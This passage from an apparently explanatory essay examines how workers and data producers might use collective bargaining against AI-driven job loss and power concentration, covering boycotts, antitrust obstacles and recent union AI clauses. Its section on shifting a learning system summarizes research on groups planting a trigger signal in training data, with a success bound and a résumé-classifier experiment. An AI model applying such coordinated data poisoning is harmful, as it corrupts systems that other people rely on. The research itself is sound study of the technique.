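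A boycott also works whether or not AI can do the workers' jobs. If 5% of the employer's customers went elsewhere, the employer would lose $2.5 million a day, or $200 million in 80 days. But most customers have nothing to gain from the raise, and each would have to give up a product they like. Withholding the workers' own purchases is a weak threat. If all of them canceled $240-a-year AI subscriptions, the AI companies would lose a combined $24 million a year. People who lose their wages to AI will also have less spending to withhold.

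### Bargaining over data and creative work

AI companies need text, images and records that other people produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that producers should negotiate together over this material.

The argument starts with the price of information, which competition pushes toward the cost of making one more copy, or almost nothing. Producers have therefore relied on copyright, secrecy, public funding or market power to earn a return. AI makes it easier to extract the useful content of published work without copying the protected parts, so less of the value goes to producers and more to companies with enough capital to exploit it. Producers may then publish less, which would eventually hurt the AI companies too.

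Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool their rights in organizations that negotiate for them. These organizations could demand payment, reports on how AI companies use the data, or limits on what the companies build with it. The organizations would also have to stop AI companies from taking the same data without negotiating.

US antitrust law is the first obstacle. Employees can bargain together through a union, but freelance journalists are legally separate businesses, and businesses that agree on a price may be breaking the law. Under the proposal, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would issue a "safe harbor," a rule stating which joint negotiations are legal. State governments might also be able to shield some of these arrangements from federal antitrust law. Szymanski (2026), who examines strikes over AI, thinks the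 antitrust and labor law obstacles can be overcome.

The law has reason to be cautious, because a group that controlled all the news in a language could charge too much or shut out newcomers. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create a "labor cartel." A safe harbor could reduce this risk by letting producers leave a group and license their work separately.

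But that freedom also brings back free riding. Suppose 1,000 similar archives exist, an AI company needs any 100 of them, and 800 owners join a group that asks $1 million per archive. The other 200 can offer theirs for $900,000 each, and the company can buy all it needs from them. The group has a much stronger position if its members own something unusual, such as court reporting from towns no other newspaper covers, or if the company needs new material every day. It has little bargaining power over work the company has already copied, unless a court or a law provides it.

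Vincent and colleagues call collective bargaining the shortest and perhaps the only path to a less concentrated information market. That seems too strong, because they don't estimate what companies would pay, and a tax on AI could also fund journalism and research. Their proposal is most promising for producers who already have a union or other organization to represent them.

### How large a group can shift a learning system?

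People can also change the data they supply instead of withholding it. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, study groups that plant a signal in a system's training data so that the system connects the signal with a result they want. They restate an earlier bound on how often this succeeds:

S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × P × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε).

Here α is the share of people who take part, and P is how often the signal appears in everyone else's data. Δ measures how strongly that data connects the signal to a different result, and ε measures how far the system is from an ideal learner. This version applies when members control both their data and its label.

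With an ideal learner and the least favorable Δ, which is 1, the group can guarantee 90% success if the signal appears in ten times as many of its own documents as of everyone else's combined. If the signal occurs naturally in one document in 100,000, one participant in 10,000 is enough. If it occurs in one document in 100, the group needs about 9% of all participants.

The earlier bound assumes everyone follows instructions perfectly. Karan and colleagues tested what happens when some people don't, using a language model that recommends careers from résumés. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words, but some used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some conditions, these mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group that made up 0.25% of the data, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group twice that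 size with 40% making mistakes.

In a set of 100,000 résumés, the smaller group would have 225 that followed the instructions and the larger group 300, yet the larger group did worse. Mistakes apparently do more harm than wasting a member's contribution, because they also train the system on a competing pattern. AI could help by inserting the signal correctly for every member.

These results show that 250 people can teach one classifier to respond to one odd signal, not that they can control a large AI model. A company that noticed the signal could remove it. Free riding is also a problem again, because someone who added nothing to the training data can use the signal later. The method seems most useful to people who keep supplying data to a particular system, such as delivery drivers on an app, and less useful to the 100,000 workers in their pay dispute.

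### What unions won in 2025 and 2026

Union contracts show what workers have obtained with their present leverage. The president of the NewsGuild told Axios that 85 to 90 of its contracts have explicit AI terms. After Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's agreement, its journalists took the company to arbitration and management dismantled the tools. Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, won terms requiring AI to support workers instead of replacing them. ZeniMax must also notify the union and negotiate before it introduces new AI tools.

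The screenwriters' 2026 contract keeps the AI protections from their 2023 strike. If studios license scripts to train generative AI, they must now tell the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss payment, according to Screen Daily. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* says this makes licensing only slightly more onerous. That seems right, since asking to discuss payment doesn't guarantee it.

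Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) reports that, in the actors' 2026 contract, producers state that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a role a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value." The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, may have trouble enforcing a statement of intent with such a broad exception.

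Other contracts have firmer wording. Eastern Illinois University agreed in 2026 not to lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI, according to contract terms collected by the teachers' union AFT (2026), though the university could still blame a layoff on its budget. In October, seven workers at a Washington bookstore ratified a contract under which AI may not replace human labor. Their national union's bargaining department supplied the clause, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. This shows how a federation can help a tiny branch.

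Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes two large unions that brought AI terms into contract talks, and an arbitration ruling that shows how some employers resist such terms.

#### Organization or favorable conditions?

Axios reports that AI protections are spreading fastest in industries with a long union history and repeated threats to people's jobs. Since these industries have both, the pattern can't show which matters more. Technology workers, by contrast, had scarce skills and high pay for years, but only 4.4% of people in computer occupations have union representation, so those advantages alone did not get most of them a contract that limits AI.

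Organizing clearly made a difference at Politico, because the journalists needed a union contract to force the company into arbitration. But the tools were inaccurate, so management probably lost little by giving them up. The bookstore probably gave up little with its promise too, because AI can help customers find books, but someone still has to unpack and shelve them. Neither case shows that a union could stop an employer from using AI that worked well and saved a lot of money.

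The screenwriters' contract is a harder test because conditions were not especially good. The WGA (2026) says it was negotiating "in the face of industry contraction." Fortune (2026) reports that the two sides agreed within weeks, unlike in 2023, when the writers went on strike. The memory of that strike, which the union itself had called, may have helped. But the studios also got four years of labor peace instead of the usual three, and the new AI terms were modest. Organization probably let the writers keep what they had won before and add only a little.

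The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* similarly argues that high union membership has not always been enough to protect workers from new technology. It recommends sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. Employers that follow the agreed limits on AI would then not have to compete with others that ignore them. But the agreement would also cover workers who pay nothing toward it.

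### Should associations trade leverage for lasting rights?

If workers' leverage is going to shrink, they have reason to use it now to win rights that will outlast it. Brookings' *Workers must use their newfound leverage to protect their careers from automation* gave similar advice during the labor shortage after the pandemic, warning that workers might have only a short time to act. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* applies the same argument to governments, arguing that they should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens.

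The case is strongest for rights that take effect when AI replaces people. Suppose the employer offers the 100,000 workers a raise of $1,500 instead of $2,000, plus $10,000 for anyone it later replaces with AI. If each worker has a 30% chance of being replaced, the promise is worth an average of $3,000 per worker if the employer keeps it. Each worker gives up $500 in exchange, so they come out ahead on average if the employer is more than one-sixth likely to keep the promise.

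A legal right still needs someone to enforce it. The federal employees who lost their union contracts had legal rights, and so did the Amazon workers who waited four years for an order to bargain. An employer that no longer needs its workers risks little beyond a lawsuit if it breaks its promise. The association should therefore ask for money in an independent trust before it asks for a promise to pay later. Shares in the company would also help, since dividends don't depend on having a job there.

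*Strike while AI is hot*, a paper from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, proposes rights that would help keep workers organized. It calls for employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it, for workers to sit on company boards, and for a levy that would give each worker a fund to spend on union membership, training or legal help. The levy is the most valuable of these for an association, because workers would not save money by staying out. Opponents could object to it as they did to agency fees, but letting workers choose how to spend the money answers part of the objection.

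In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommends passing the PRO Act. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* recommends sectoral bargaining and boards that set standards for whole industries. These laws would take longer to win than a contract, but they could also protect workers who have no union yet.

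Most associations should seek lasting rights now, because contracts have to be renewed. When the screenwriters' agreement expires in May 2030, they will have to defend its AI terms with whatever leverage they have left. But an association shouldn't give up all its immediate gains for a law that may never pass. Members who see no raise may leave, and fewer people would then be left to defend the law. The dockworkers' agreement is a better model, because they won both immediate raises and lasting pensions while the ports still needed their labor.
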